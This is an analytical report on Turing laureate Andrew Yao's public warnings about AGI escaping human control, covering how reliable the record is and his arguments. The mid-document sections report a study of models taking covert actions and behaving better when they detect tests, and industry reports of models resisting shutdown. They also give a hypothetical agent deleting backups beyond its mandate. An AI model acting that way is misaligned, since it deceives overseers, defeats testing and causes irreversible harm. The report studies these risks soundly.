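# Andrew Chi-Chih Yao's speeches on AGI risk and AI safety

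## Who Andrew Yao is and what record the speeches left

Andrew Chi-Chih Yao (姚期智, or Yao Qizhi in mainland spelling) is a theoretical computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Since at least 2023, he has told audiences, most of them in China, that advanced AI could escape human control. He won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in 2000 for work on the theory of computation, including cryptography, pseudorandom number generation, and the amount of communication two parties need to solve a problem together.

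Yao left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004 and has been dean of its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences since 2010. The "Yao Class" (姚班), a computer science programme that Yao founded there, has sent many leading researchers into Chinese AI, according to Wang's (2026) China Newsweek report, *知名院士，发出警醒*. Yao is also dean of Tsinghua's College of AI and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, whose name uses the characters of Yao's given name. In 2026 Yao became chair of a new academic conference within the World AI Conference (WAIC), held each July in Shanghai. Outside China, Yao is best known in AI safety as a co-founder of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where senior scientists from China and the West agree on joint statements.

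Yao's background in cryptography shapes the later speeches. Cryptographers judge a system by whether it withstands the strongest attacker they are willing to allow, not just the attacks tried so far. In the model that Danny Dolev and Yao published in the early 1980s, the attacker can read, block, alter and forge any message on the network but cannot break the encryption. Similarly, under Yao's definition of a pseudorandom generator, the output passes as random only if no efficient algorithm can tell it from coin flips noticeably better than by guessing.

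Cryptographers also prove security from assumptions that they write down. A typical proof shows that anyone who could break the system could, with little extra work, solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard to solve in practice, such as factoring a large enough number. If the assumption is false, or an attacker does something the model doesn't include, the proof no longer guarantees security.

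The vocabulary of AI risk is less exact. Artificial general intelligence (AGI, 通用人工智能) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, and there is no agreed test for when it has arrived. Alignment (对齐) means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. An existential risk (生存风险) is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control over its future.

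Chinese authors define "existential risk" differently. In an opinion column, *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究*, Yu (2026) credits Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute with a definition that covers permanent and severe damage to humanity's potential as well as extinction. In *人工智能生存性风险*, Yao Xu (not Andrew Yao) and Zhang Ao (2024) of Fudan University in Shanghai tie existential risk to AGI and superintelligence. But they trace its present forms mostly to AI systems with the wrong goals, and they include problems with algorithms and jobs among the results. A Chinese headline about "existential" risk may therefore refer to something milder than extinction.

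### What survives of the speeches

Yao's warnings reached the public mostly through journalists, whose reports vary a great deal in quality. On 10 June 2023, Yao held a dialogue with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, at the BAAI Conference (智源大会), the yearly Beijing meeting of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. An English account, Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023), reads like machine translation. The event appears in it as the "Beijing Zhijing Conference", and Russell is quoted as saying of large language models that "We don't know why it brings wealth", which he is unlikely to have said. The two may well have spoken English on stage, in which case their words were translated into Chinese and back, and Yao's quotes are no more reliable than Russell's.

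The Chinese word 安全 covers both "safety" and "security", so even a careful translator has to choose between them. Reports of Yao's remarks at WAIC in July 2025 differ in their choice. Jin (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, wrote "safety" for the business outlet Yicai, while GMT8 Press' *Yao Qizhi* (2025) has "security" for what is plainly the same remark. To an English reader, "safety" suggests accidents and loss of control, while "security" suggests hackers. The reports also disagree about the occasion, which Jin describes as an interview with Yicai and GMT8 Press as a statement at the conference on 26 July.

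Paraphrase loses more of a speaker's wording than translation does. Sun (2024), in *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*, reports Yao's appearance at WAIC in 2024 almost entirely in indirect speech. The longest quotation in that part of the article, about machines with enough computing power, is supposedly Yao quoting Alan Turing. Sun gives no source for it, so it isn't safe to cite as Turing's wording.

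The best report is Hu's *姚期智：如果未来5-10年量子AI登场* (2026), written for the Shanghai news site The Paper. It quotes Yao's lecture of 19 July 2026 at length in Chinese and describes the discussion afterwards. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國學者姚期智：量子AI將成全新認知工具* (2026) appeared the same evening and uses largely the same sentences, so it is not independent confirmation.

Reposting also confuses dates. Guangming Online's *“人工智能技术及其应用进展”专题边会在巴黎举行* (2026) describes a keynote Yao gave in Paris on 11 February 2025, at a side event of that year's AI Action Summit, but the copy on the web portal Sina is dated sixteen months after the speech. The host was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to national AI safety institutes.

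Headlines are a poor guide to what Yao said. The title of Wang's report on WAIC 2026 translates as "Well-known academician sounds a warning", yet most of the article concerns research and universities. The only evidence for Yao's June 2025 remark on deception (an AI system causing people to believe something false in a way that serves the system's objective) is a headline in a list of related articles beside Hu's report on the website ScienceNet. It translates as "Academician Yao Qizhi: AI deception creates 'existential' risk". This listing establishes the subject and month of the remark, but not the venue or Yao's wording.

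The quotations in Sina's *83岁中科院院士姚期智喊话AI治理* (2026) are not evidence of Yao's views, even where they sound plausible. The article ends with a notice that AI generated the text. It also gives Yao's age as 83, when he was 79, and quotes an interview of 18 July 2026 without naming the outlet that conducted it.

In this record, the gist of a report is safer to rely on than its wording, and Chinese quotations under a reporter's byline are safer than English paraphrase. Signed texts are better than either. Yao signed the IDAIS statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and co-wrote a paper on extreme AI risks that *Science* published in May 2024. The wording of these texts is certain, though many others also signed or co-wrote them.

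The table lists Yao's public appearances that bear on AI risk. It includes the Tengchong Scientists Forum in Yunnan province, where Yao warned about misuse of AI in biology, according to Science and Technology Daily (2025). The language he spoke is unconfirmed in every case, though he may have spoken English in the dialogues with Russell and with Gilles Brassard, a Canadian pioneer of quantum cryptography. A dash marks any other unconfirmed detail.

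| Date | Venue | Title | Form | Language spoken | Best surviving record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2023 | BAAI Conference, Beijing | — | Dialogue with Stuart Russell | Unconfirmed, perhaps English | Wallstreetcn: English summary, badly translated |
| 4–6 July 2024 | WAIC, Shanghai | — | Remarks | Unconfirmed | Sun: English paraphrase |
| 11 February 2025 | Side event of the AI Action Summit, Paris | — | Keynote lecture | Unconfirmed | Guangming Online: Chinese summary |
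| June 2025 | — | — | Remark on deception | Unconfirmed | Headline on ScienceNet |
| 26 July 2025 | WAIC, Shanghai | — | Interview or conference remarks | Unconfirmed | Jin: English paraphrase |
| 25 October 2025 | Bund Summit, Shanghai | — | — | Unconfirmed | — |
| 5–8 December 2025 | Tengchong Scientists Forum, Yunnan | — | Remarks | Unconfirmed | Science and Technology Daily: English summary |
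| 18 July 2026 | WAIC, forum on intelligence in the physical world | — | Dialogue with Gilles Brassard | Unconfirmed, perhaps English | Wang: Chinese report with quotations |
| July 2026, by the 18th | WAIC, forum on remaking the university | — | Remarks | Unconfirmed | Wang: Chinese paraphrase |
| 19 July 2026 | WAIC, Thinkers' Forum | 人工智能的威力及其局限 ("The power of AI and its limits") | Lecture, then discussion | Unconfirmed, quoted in Chinese | Hu: Chinese report with long quotations |

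### Reading a prominent scientist in China

Even an accurate quotation doesn't show whether Yao meant what he said. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay on three of Yao's peers, suggests that experienced speakers in China will probably keep quiet about beliefs that conflict with Communist Party guidelines, and that a prominent figure sometimes repeats a message on instruction. But intellectuals have considerable room to comment on their own fields where the leadership has not yet settled on a view, and what they choose to say is some indication of what they think.

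AI risk appears to be such a subject. In July 2026 People's Daily, the party's newspaper, ran *人工智能学会“使坏”，我们怎么办* (2026), or "AI Has Learned to 'Misbehave', What Do We Do?" That same month Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety and governance institute in Beijing, said at the World Peace Forum in the city that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed (Guancha, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*, 2026). Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the state-backed BAAI, signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, according to Logogram.

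Others lean the opposite way. In Caixin's *对话龚克：AI发展必须与安全统一* (2026), the scientist Gong Ke argues that nobody can demand absolute safety and stand still, and that the greatest danger lies in not developing AI. Because these scientists disagree openly, they are probably not all repeating a prescribed position.

Some statements are still much less risky to make than others. On the day of Yao's remarks at WAIC in 2025, Premier Li Qiang opened the conference by calling for joint governance of AI (Geopolitechs, 2025). A scientist who called for governance that afternoon ran no risk, so the call is little evidence of private conviction. A specific claim that goes further than the official line, such as one about extinction, is stronger evidence. Silence is very little evidence, since a speaker may have judged a subject, such as the state's own uses of AI, unwise to raise.

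Officials and scientists may also use the same words for different things. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of commentary on a speech by Xi Jinping at WAIC, points to an essay in the party's leading theory journal. Taken at face value, the essay suggests a broad idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI, whereas Western debate stresses existential risk from superintelligence. So Yao and a party official who both ask that AI stay under human control may agree on less than it seems. Dong (2025) makes a related complaint in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an article from Tsinghua. At WAIC in 2025, scientists and policymakers from several countries nodded along to a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, but Dong argues that their apparent consensus masked "a profound paradox".

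The case that the warnings are sincere rests largely on their audience. Logogram's author thinks it quite unlikely that Chinese scientists issue warnings to fool foreigners. Most of the statements in the essay are in Chinese and on local platforms, and many come from events in China with only Chinese audiences and no promotion abroad, so if they are propaganda, they have mainly influenced the Chinese public.

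This argument is weaker for Yao than for the scientists in the essay, because Russell shared the stage in Beijing, the Paris event was for an international audience, and WAIC in 2024 and 2025 was also a high-level meeting on global AI governance. Yao's persistence is better evidence. Logogram's author suspects that some Chinese experts comment on AI safety to be seen as farsighted technologists on the world stage, and thinks this is more likely the more recent and less substantive their engagement is. Yao has kept at the subject since 2023, signed detailed joint statements, and had the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute host safety meetings. As a Turing laureate, he also has less need of the prestige.

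Yao has institutional interests. According to Logogram, Zhang Bo, another senior Tsinghua scientist, has some incentive to stress safety because he is chief scientist of a company that sells AI safeguards. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute was a partner in the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, and within days Yao told Jin that the city could become one of the world's most important hubs for AI safety governance. That interest is a reason to discount his praise of Shanghai, but much less of a reason to discount his warnings, which he was already giving in Beijing two years earlier.

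## Yao's case that AGI could escape human control

Yao's argument that people could lose control of AGI has four steps: AGI is coming sooner than people expected; AI systems that learn from data lack the theoretical guarantees of designed algorithms; once such systems are intelligent enough, they will deceive people; and if they become smarter than people, people may be unable to control them. Yao doesn't appear to have made all four points in one speech. He made the point about deception in June 2025 and the other three at WAIC a month later, so the order and some of the links between them are this report's reconstruction.

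A year earlier, Yao had described where this danger fits among the risks of AI. On 4 July 2024, he spoke on a WAIC panel with two other Turing laureates, Raj Reddy and Manuel Blum. Gao, Ye, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信*, a report for Shanghai's Xinmin Evening News, write that he divided the risks into three kinds. First, AI enlarges the risks that the internet already poses. Second, it creates social risks, such as unemployment, by upending the structure of society. Third, it may be so disruptive that it poses an existential risk. Yao added that scientists care more about the first and third kinds. Zhang Yi (2024), in *立即行动，共商共享*, reported for the newspaper Wenhui Daily that Yao also wanted officials, lawyers and economists involved in governing AI, so he presumably meant to leave unemployment largely to others.

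Sun's English article left out the division and focused on a remark that AI makes data security 100 times harder to manage. In the Chinese report, Yao uses the remark to illustrate the internet risks, saying that information technology has already made data hard to manage and that AI will make it a hundred times (百倍) harder. The phrase is a common Chinese way of saying "enormously", and neither report gives a calculation for the figure.

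Yao also invoked Alan Turing for the idea that nobody can predict what machines will do once they have enough computing power. Whatever the source of Sun's wording, Turing did express similar ideas. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what happens inside it. In a 1951 lecture, he said he expected machines to take control at some stage. However, a machine can be unpredictable without being uncontrollable. For example, people can switch off a strong chess program even though they can't predict its next move.

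### Fast progress without guarantees

At WAIC in July 2025, Yao said that everyone feels the AGI era is arriving faster than they had imagined, according to GMT8 Press. He was describing a shared impression, and neither GMT8 Press nor Jin gives a date for AGI or a measure of the speed. In his argument, the faster arrival leaves less time to find methods of control, and the many commercial applications that follow will make more people depend on systems that nobody fully understands.

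This premise was disputed at WAIC a year earlier. Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, told the 2024 conference by video that Silicon Valley keeps promoting the belief that AGI will arrive by 2030 or even 2027. He warned that people who believe it stop caring about the faults of present systems. According to Zhang Yi, Marcus also thought that large models might have reached diminishing returns, since GPT-4 Turbo seemed little better than GPT-4. Later progress has made that point outdated. His warning has held up better, though Yao drew the opposite lesson from fast progress, that safety matters more.

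In the part of his argument closest to his own field, Yao told Jin that AI safety, unlike traditional algorithm design, has no theoretical guarantee. A programmer who writes a sorting algorithm can prove that it puts every possible list in order, including lists that nobody has tried. A large language model gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well. Its developers can test it on many inputs, but those tests don't guarantee how it will behave on others.

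Stuart Russell had made much the same point alongside Yao in Beijing in June 2023. Engineers can show how an aeroplane's shape and engines keep it in the air, he argued, but nobody can connect a large language model's properties to its inner workings, because nobody understands those workings (Wallstreetcn).

A missing proof is not evidence of danger, however. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, relying on experience of its effects. If AI systems were like drugs in this respect, careful testing would provide much of the assurance needed, and Yao's contrast with algorithms would show only that AI engineering falls short of a theorist's standards. But testing works much less well on a system that behaves differently when it is under test, so the argument depends heavily on the step about deception.

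### The deception remark of June 2025

The remark appears in the ScienceNet headline and, in English, in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI): "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." Yao also called for attention to "existential risks" from AI. MIRI, an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, cites a South China Morning Post article by Vanessa Cai from 24 June 2025.

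Judging by the dates, Yao probably made the remark the day before, at the Fangtang Forum (方塘论坛) at Tsinghua. Li (2025) reports in China Youth Daily that Yao was a guest at the forum, which brought together scientists, philosophers and sociologists around the theme of the "ethical singularity" of the AI era. The organisers held it on Turing's birthday.

The Chinese wording is unconfirmed, which matters here because a natural Chinese phrase for "will deceive" would include 会 (*huì*). This word can express a prediction, but it can also mean "is able to" or "is liable to". If Yao used it, the sentence could mean that intelligent models will be able to deceive people, a much weaker claim than that they all will.

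There is good evidence for the modest claim. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how often models take "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about written rules against such conduct before acting. They tested the models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 simulated environments, that differed considerably from the training tasks. After the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

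So by 2025 models could mislead people, and some did so without being instructed to. It is harder to infer a tendency from the 13% figure, because the researchers built situations likely to elicit covert action, and such situations are far rarer in ordinary use. The thirtyfold fall after one kind of training counts against the idea that deception inevitably comes with intelligence.

But the researchers also found that models often recognised that they were being tested and behaved better as a result. Part of the fall may therefore reflect better detection of tests. That would be worse for a developer than a high rate, which is at least visible. Even a rate of 0.4% would produce 4,000 covert actions in a million comparable situations if it carried over to real use, which the study doesn't establish.

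A capable system could also escape human control without deceiving anyone. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to cut computing costs, and overnight the agent deletes other departments' backups while accurately logging every deletion. The backups are gone before anyone reads the log. Accurate reports are little help if the system acts faster than people can read them, so Yao's conclusion may depend less on the deception step than it seems to.

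Chinese officials have since taken up the subject, which sounded rather bold when Yao raised it in June 2025. According to MIRI, in September 2026 TC260, the country's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, listed deception and autonomous disobedience among the risks of models. It also covered industry reports of models resisting shutdown and breaking containment.

### From smarter machines to uncontrollable ones

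Yao was most cautious about the last step. Jin and GMT8 Press both report that he attributed it to AI experts who think that AGI may surpass human intelligence and then be hard for people to control. These accounts don't support quoting Yao himself as predicting loss of control. However, the 2024 *Science* paper he co-wrote includes an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems among the risks.

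The reports don't include a reason why greater intelligence should defeat control. Russell offered one in 2023, when he said that humans might lose control of their future just as gorillas lost control of theirs because of humans. But gorillas did not design humans, had no say in what humans wanted, and never got to test an early version. AI developers have these advantages, though it is unclear whether they are enough to keep AGI under control.

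Fast progress shortens the developers' head start. Without guarantees, they must rely on tests, which are less informative if the system can deceive its testers. Loss of control still isn't certain, because the system would also need an objective that conflicts with what people want and enough access to money, computers or people to act on it. Yao argues for neither in the record of the 2025 remarks, so the argument supports no claim stronger than "may be impossible to control." He doesn't seem to have meant anything stronger, since he also told Jin that people worldwide could enjoy a better life if safety governance was done well.

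### The owners behind the machines

In the June 2023 dialogue, Yao had instead argued that people should not assume machines are fair. He said machines may try to change human behaviour, or rather their owners may want to influence how other people behave and hide that aim behind complex programs. He also seems to have asked how to prevent people from building powerful AI to pursue their own goals at others' expense, though Wallstreetcn's sentence is somewhat garbled.

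In this scenario, the owner has perfect control of the machine, so aligning it better with the owner's wishes would make matters worse for everyone else. The argument doesn't require AGI, since it already applies to a recommendation system that steers its users towards whatever pays its owner. Like the 2025 argument, it depends on outsiders being unable to tell what a complex program is for by inspecting it. A cryptographer would find this familiar, having learned to treat the other party to a transaction as a possible cheat.

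Yao concluded that humans need to solve their own problems before considering how to control AI. The rest of Wallstreetcn's account suggests he meant this practically, since he called the present an important window and wanted people to agree on how to govern AI before AGI existed and an arms race began. Taken literally, his conclusion would leave little hope of controlling AI, because people have never settled their conflicts and AI developers are not going to wait. Russell's chief worry that day was similar. He pointed to technology companies that compete with little apparent constraint and have said they won't stop building more powerful systems.

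Yao returned to human misuse at the Tengchong forum in December 2025, warning that someone could use large language models to help synthesise harmful DNA sequences (Sun and Zhao, 2025, *Scientists Discuss Future of Science and AI*, Science and Technology Daily). He proposed a screening system that combines biology with cryptography. Firms that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, but customers want to keep their designs private, and publishing the list would help an attacker. Cryptography lets two parties compare secrets and learn only the result. Yao founded this line of research in 1982 with the puzzle of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth.

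Yao describes two threats in his speeches, and a safeguard against one can do nothing about the other. DNA screening would stop some customers who intend to kill, whether or not AI systems ever deceive anyone. A model that reliably obeyed its owner would remove much of his 2025 worry about deception, but it would not reduce his 2023 worry about people misusing AI.

### LeCun, Reddy and Zhang Bo

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a technical case against any early danger when he spoke to the BAAI Conference by video on 9 June 2023, the day before Yao's dialogue with Russell. In the rough transcript accompanying PingWest's *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法* (2023), he argues that machine learning systems don't really reason or plan, because they perform a roughly constant number of computational steps between input and output. He says that AI is "nowhere near reaching human level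 intelligence" and that no machine could learn to drive in about 20 hours, as a teenager does, or learn to clear a dinner table in minutes, as a ten-year-old can.

LeCun added a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token independently has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct only about 37% of the time.

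This description of AI is now out of date. The formula assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the models often catch and correct their own errors along the way. They also use more steps on harder problems, so the amount of computation is no longer fixed. By 2026 BAAI, which had hosted LeCun's talk, was describing AI systems that propose hypotheses, design experiments, analyse data and draw conclusions on their own (Wang). The point about the dinner table has held up better. At Tengchong, Wang Xingxing, head of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, admitted that robots still struggled in unfamiliar surroundings and that data for training them was scarce, according to Sun and Zhao.

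LeCun still regards language models as a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, and in November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to found a company that builds "world models", which predict the consequences of actions. In the 2023 talk he also proposed a way to provide the missing guarantees. A system of his design would choose actions by minimising written cost functions, some of which would be fixed safety limits, so its designers could guarantee that it respected those limits. He conceded that no one had built such a system. The guarantee would be only as good as the cost functions and the world model, because a system that wrongly predicted that an action was harmless would satisfy its safety limits and still cause harm.

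On the panel with Yao in 2024, Reddy, a pioneer of speech recognition, objected to the emphasis on danger and argued that people should not stop progress out of fear of its negative effects. He calculated that if AI made everyone ten times as productive, world output could rise from $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion a year (Sun). The calculation is crude, since ten times as much office work doesn't yield ten times as much farmland. But his underlying point is fair. Delay also harms people, including those whom a richer world could have fed or cured, and a warning that leaves them out is incomplete.

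How far this answers Yao depends on what he wanted. In reports of the panel, he calls for many professions to share in managing the risks and doesn't ask anyone to stop. Reddy's other remark is therefore more of a problem for him. Reddy said that everyone is concerned about AI safety, but that there is no clear answer as to what research and investment it needs. Yao's 2024 remarks, as reported, don't answer that question either.

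Zhang Bo, Yao's senior colleague at Tsinghua, described loss of control as a present problem in a 2022 speech, before any of Yao's remarks. He recalled that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machine intelligence approached or surpassed their own. Instead, he said, "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary", in Logogram's translation. He was referring to neural networks that are neither robust nor explainable, and to deepfakes that swindlers were already using. If he is right, it is a mistake to wait for AGI before worrying about control.

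But Zhang and Yao mean different things by control. The weak systems Zhang describes do things their makers didn't intend and can't explain, but people can still switch them off. In 2025 Yao was concerned about a system that people might be unable to correct at all. Zhang partly supports Yao's conclusion, because he sees a tension between intelligence and control. In his view, people who want intelligent machines must allow them some freedom and initiative. He disagreed with Yao about misuse, and in 2022 dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons.

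### October 2025 and the dialogue with Brassard

In October 2025 Yao signed an open letter on superintelligence alongside Geoffrey Hinton and the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The letter calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. This is stricter than the pause described by DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper. It also goes well beyond the reports of Yao's speeches, and Reddy's objection does apply to it. What Yao said about AGI at the Bund Summit in Shanghai on 25 October is unconfirmed, so the letter is the better guide to his position that autumn.

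Yao sounded quite different nine months later, in a dialogue with Gilles Brassard at WAIC on 18 July 2026. According to Wang, he predicted that AI in five years would be nothing like today's, and that applying it to almost any field could bring surprising results. He cautioned that the good times would not stay easy, because AI would keep raising the standard for publishing research. He saw the crucial question as how people could form better teams with AI tools, and said even the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Tsinghua would stay at the frontier only if their teachers and students adapted quickly. At another forum, he predicted major breakthroughs in education within three to five years and described people and AI as members of a team. Wang records nothing about deception or catastrophe.

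The change of occasion explains most of this. The forum was about science in the physical world, and Brassard has no particular standing on AI risk. Wang also chose what to report. More importantly, Yao had attended an IDAIS meeting in London on 17–19 April 2026, where participants signed a statement on AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The university's English announcement, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, also mentions potential loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems. Yao's attendance makes it unlikely that he had stopped believing in the danger.

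Yao's emphasis may still have shifted somewhat. In 2025 he treated fast progress as a reason to make AI safer, while with Brassard he treated it as a reason for people to adapt. These positions are compatible. But a team depends on trust, and a year earlier Yao had predicted that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive the people they work with.

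## What mathematics can guarantee about AI

On 19 July 2026, the day after the dialogue with Brassard, Yao lectured at WAIC's Thinkers' Forum on "The power of AI and its limits" (人工智能的威力及其局限). He noted that many people now fear that AI will escape control, but he thought its power was limited. AI, he said, is still a Turing machine, the simple model of a computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, with a great deal of data added. So it can't solve the halting problem, and it can't break well-founded encryption or quantum key distribution, a way of agreeing on secret keys by sending particles of light. Yao argued that engineers can use these limits to design safer AI systems.

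Hu reported the lecture that evening. A fuller text, Turing AI's *图灵奖得主姚期智最新演讲* (2026), appeared on Sina three days later. Turing AI (图灵人工智能), an account on the messaging app WeChat, edited it from a recording with help from Kimi, a Chinese AI model, and Yao did not review it. The text is more reliable than Hu's report for the argument, but not for the exact wording.

In this transcript, Yao starts with what machine learning changed. A developer begins with a template for an algorithm, which contains an adjustable parameter θ (in a large language model, billions of numbers). The developer needs to know whether any setting of θ does the job and whether a computer can find that setting from data in reasonable time. In classical computer science, researchers answer both questions together by mathematical analysis. Machine learning relies on data instead, without the analysis that would provide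 a proof. This helps explain why, as Yao had told Jin a year earlier, AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A solution to the halting problem would be a program that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever.

Suppose somebody has written such a program, H. A programmer can then use H to build another program, D, which takes the text of any program P as its input. D runs H to find out whether P stops when given its own text. D then goes into an endless loop if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's output is about D itself, and D does the opposite. H is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

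The proof still holds if H is trained on data, because any training set is finite and a programmer could copy all of it into the text of H. Quantum computers wouldn't help either. Hu reports that Yao expects quantum AI to give people tools beyond the limits of existing Turing machines, but this can only be true of speed. An ordinary computer with enough time and memory can simulate a quantum one, so a quantum computer can't solve any problem that is impossible for ordinary computers.

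Every real computer has finite memory, which makes the problem solvable in principle. A machine with *n* bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, and if it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. But for 1,000 bits, about enough for one or two lines of text, that means waiting roughly 10³⁰¹ steps.

In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly everything a safety inspector would want to know about a program's behaviour. Under Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a checker could decide whether any program will ever send a missile launch order. For any program P, an inspector could write a new program that runs P in a sealed-off part of memory, where P can't send anything, and then sends the order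 if and only if P stops. Checking the new program would reveal whether P stops, which would solve the halting problem, and that is impossible.

The theorem rules out a checker for all programs, but people can still prove things about particular ones. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that prints the number 7 and stops will never launch a missile. It is harder to prove whether a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem will ever stop. Nobody knew for more than 350 years, until Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s that it wouldn't. It is also possible to build a checker that outputs "safe" when it finds a proof and "don't know" otherwise, and a cautious operator can refuse to run any program without a proof.

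The halting problem also doesn't make AI less dangerous. People can't solve it either, and an AI system doesn't need to solve it to outdo them at chess, hacking or persuasion. If anything, the limit is a bigger obstacle for the people overseeing AI, because an inspector who promises to certify any AI system needs a checker that can't exist, while a system with a harmful objective needs only one plan that works. Encryption is a more promising limit, because the attacker, rather than the inspector, has to solve the hard problem.

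### What ElGamal encryption guarantees

Yao's example was ElGamal, a public-key encryption system that Taher Elgamal published in 1985. Anybody can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can read it. The arithmetic is modulo a prime number *p*, so only the remainder after division by *p* counts.

Take *p* = 23 and a base *g* = 5. The receiver picks a secret key, 6, and publishes 5⁶ mod 23 = 8. A sender with the message 7 picks a random exponent, say 3, and calculates two numbers:

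- 5³ mod 23 = 10
- 7 × 8³ mod 23 = 7 × 6 mod 23 = 19

The ciphertext is (10, 19). The receiver raises 10 to the power of the secret key and gets 10⁶ mod 23 = 6, the number the sender multiplied the message by. Dividing 19 by 6, modulo 23, recovers the message, 7.

An eavesdropper who wants the secret key has to find the power of 5 that leaves 8. That is easy here, because the successive powers leave 5, 2, 10, 4, 20 and 8, so the answer is the sixth. With a prime of more than 600 digits, trying every power is hopeless, and nobody has published a method that is fast enough on an ordinary computer. Mathematicians call this the discrete logarithm problem.

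The two records of the lecture differ on how much this proves. In Hu's account, cryptographers have proved that systems such as ElGamal, with their solid mathematical assumptions, resist attack by any computer system, including AI. The claim in Turing AI's transcript is narrower. There, ElGamal provably withstands a chosen-plaintext attack "under recognised mathematical assumptions". In such an attack, someone encrypts as many messages of their own choice as they like, perhaps ten thousand, and studies the results. The formal standard is stricter than keeping the key secret. The attacker picks two messages, receives the encryption of one, and must be unable to tell which it is noticeably better than by guessing. (To meet this standard, real systems also restrict which numbers they use, because the simple version above leaks a little about the message.)

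The narrower claim is correct and Hu's version is too strong. The proof assumes that an eavesdropper who sees the 8 and the 10 can't distinguish the 6, which hides the message, from a random number. Nobody has proved this for large primes, and a proof that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two would also prove P ≠ NP, the best-known conjecture in computer science. Cryptographers believe the assumption mainly because clever people have tried to refute it for decades and failed.

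The assumption is false for a large quantum computer. Yao told the audience about Peter Shor, who showed in the 1990s that such a machine could factor large numbers and break many encryption systems. Shor's method also finds discrete logarithms. In the example, the value of 5ᵃ × 8ᵇ mod 23 stays the same whenever *b* rises by one and *a* falls by six, because 8 is 5⁶ mod 23. A quantum computer can find this repeating pattern quickly even for enormous primes, which reveals the secret key. Google's Willow chip, which Yao praised, has about 100 qubits, far too few to attack keys of realistic size.

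An attacker can also do damage without a quantum computer or the key. Suppose the 7 is a sum of money, and someone on the network doubles the second half of the ciphertext from 19 to 38, which is 15 modulo 23. The receiver decrypts (10, 15) and gets 14. ElGamal on its own has no defence against this, although Dolev and Yao's model includes this kind of attacker. Other schemes add a check for tampering. Yao almost certainly didn't mean that ElGamal alone resists every attack, and he doesn't make that claim in the transcript.

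### HAWK and the trust in assumptions

Nine days after the lecture, the American AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way of proving who sent a message). HAWK was designed to resist quantum computers and was a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the model had earlier found programming errors in software that implements cryptography, but this flaw was in the algorithm itself.

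*Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model halved HAWK's key strength in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so halving it cuts an attacker's work by far more than half. Breaking a 128-bit key takes around 2¹²⁸ steps, while breaking a 64-bit key takes around 2⁶⁴, which a rich attacker can manage. The attack used a previously unnoticed symmetry in HAWK's underlying lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (SC Media, 2026) reports that the attack recovered the key for HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge, in about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores.

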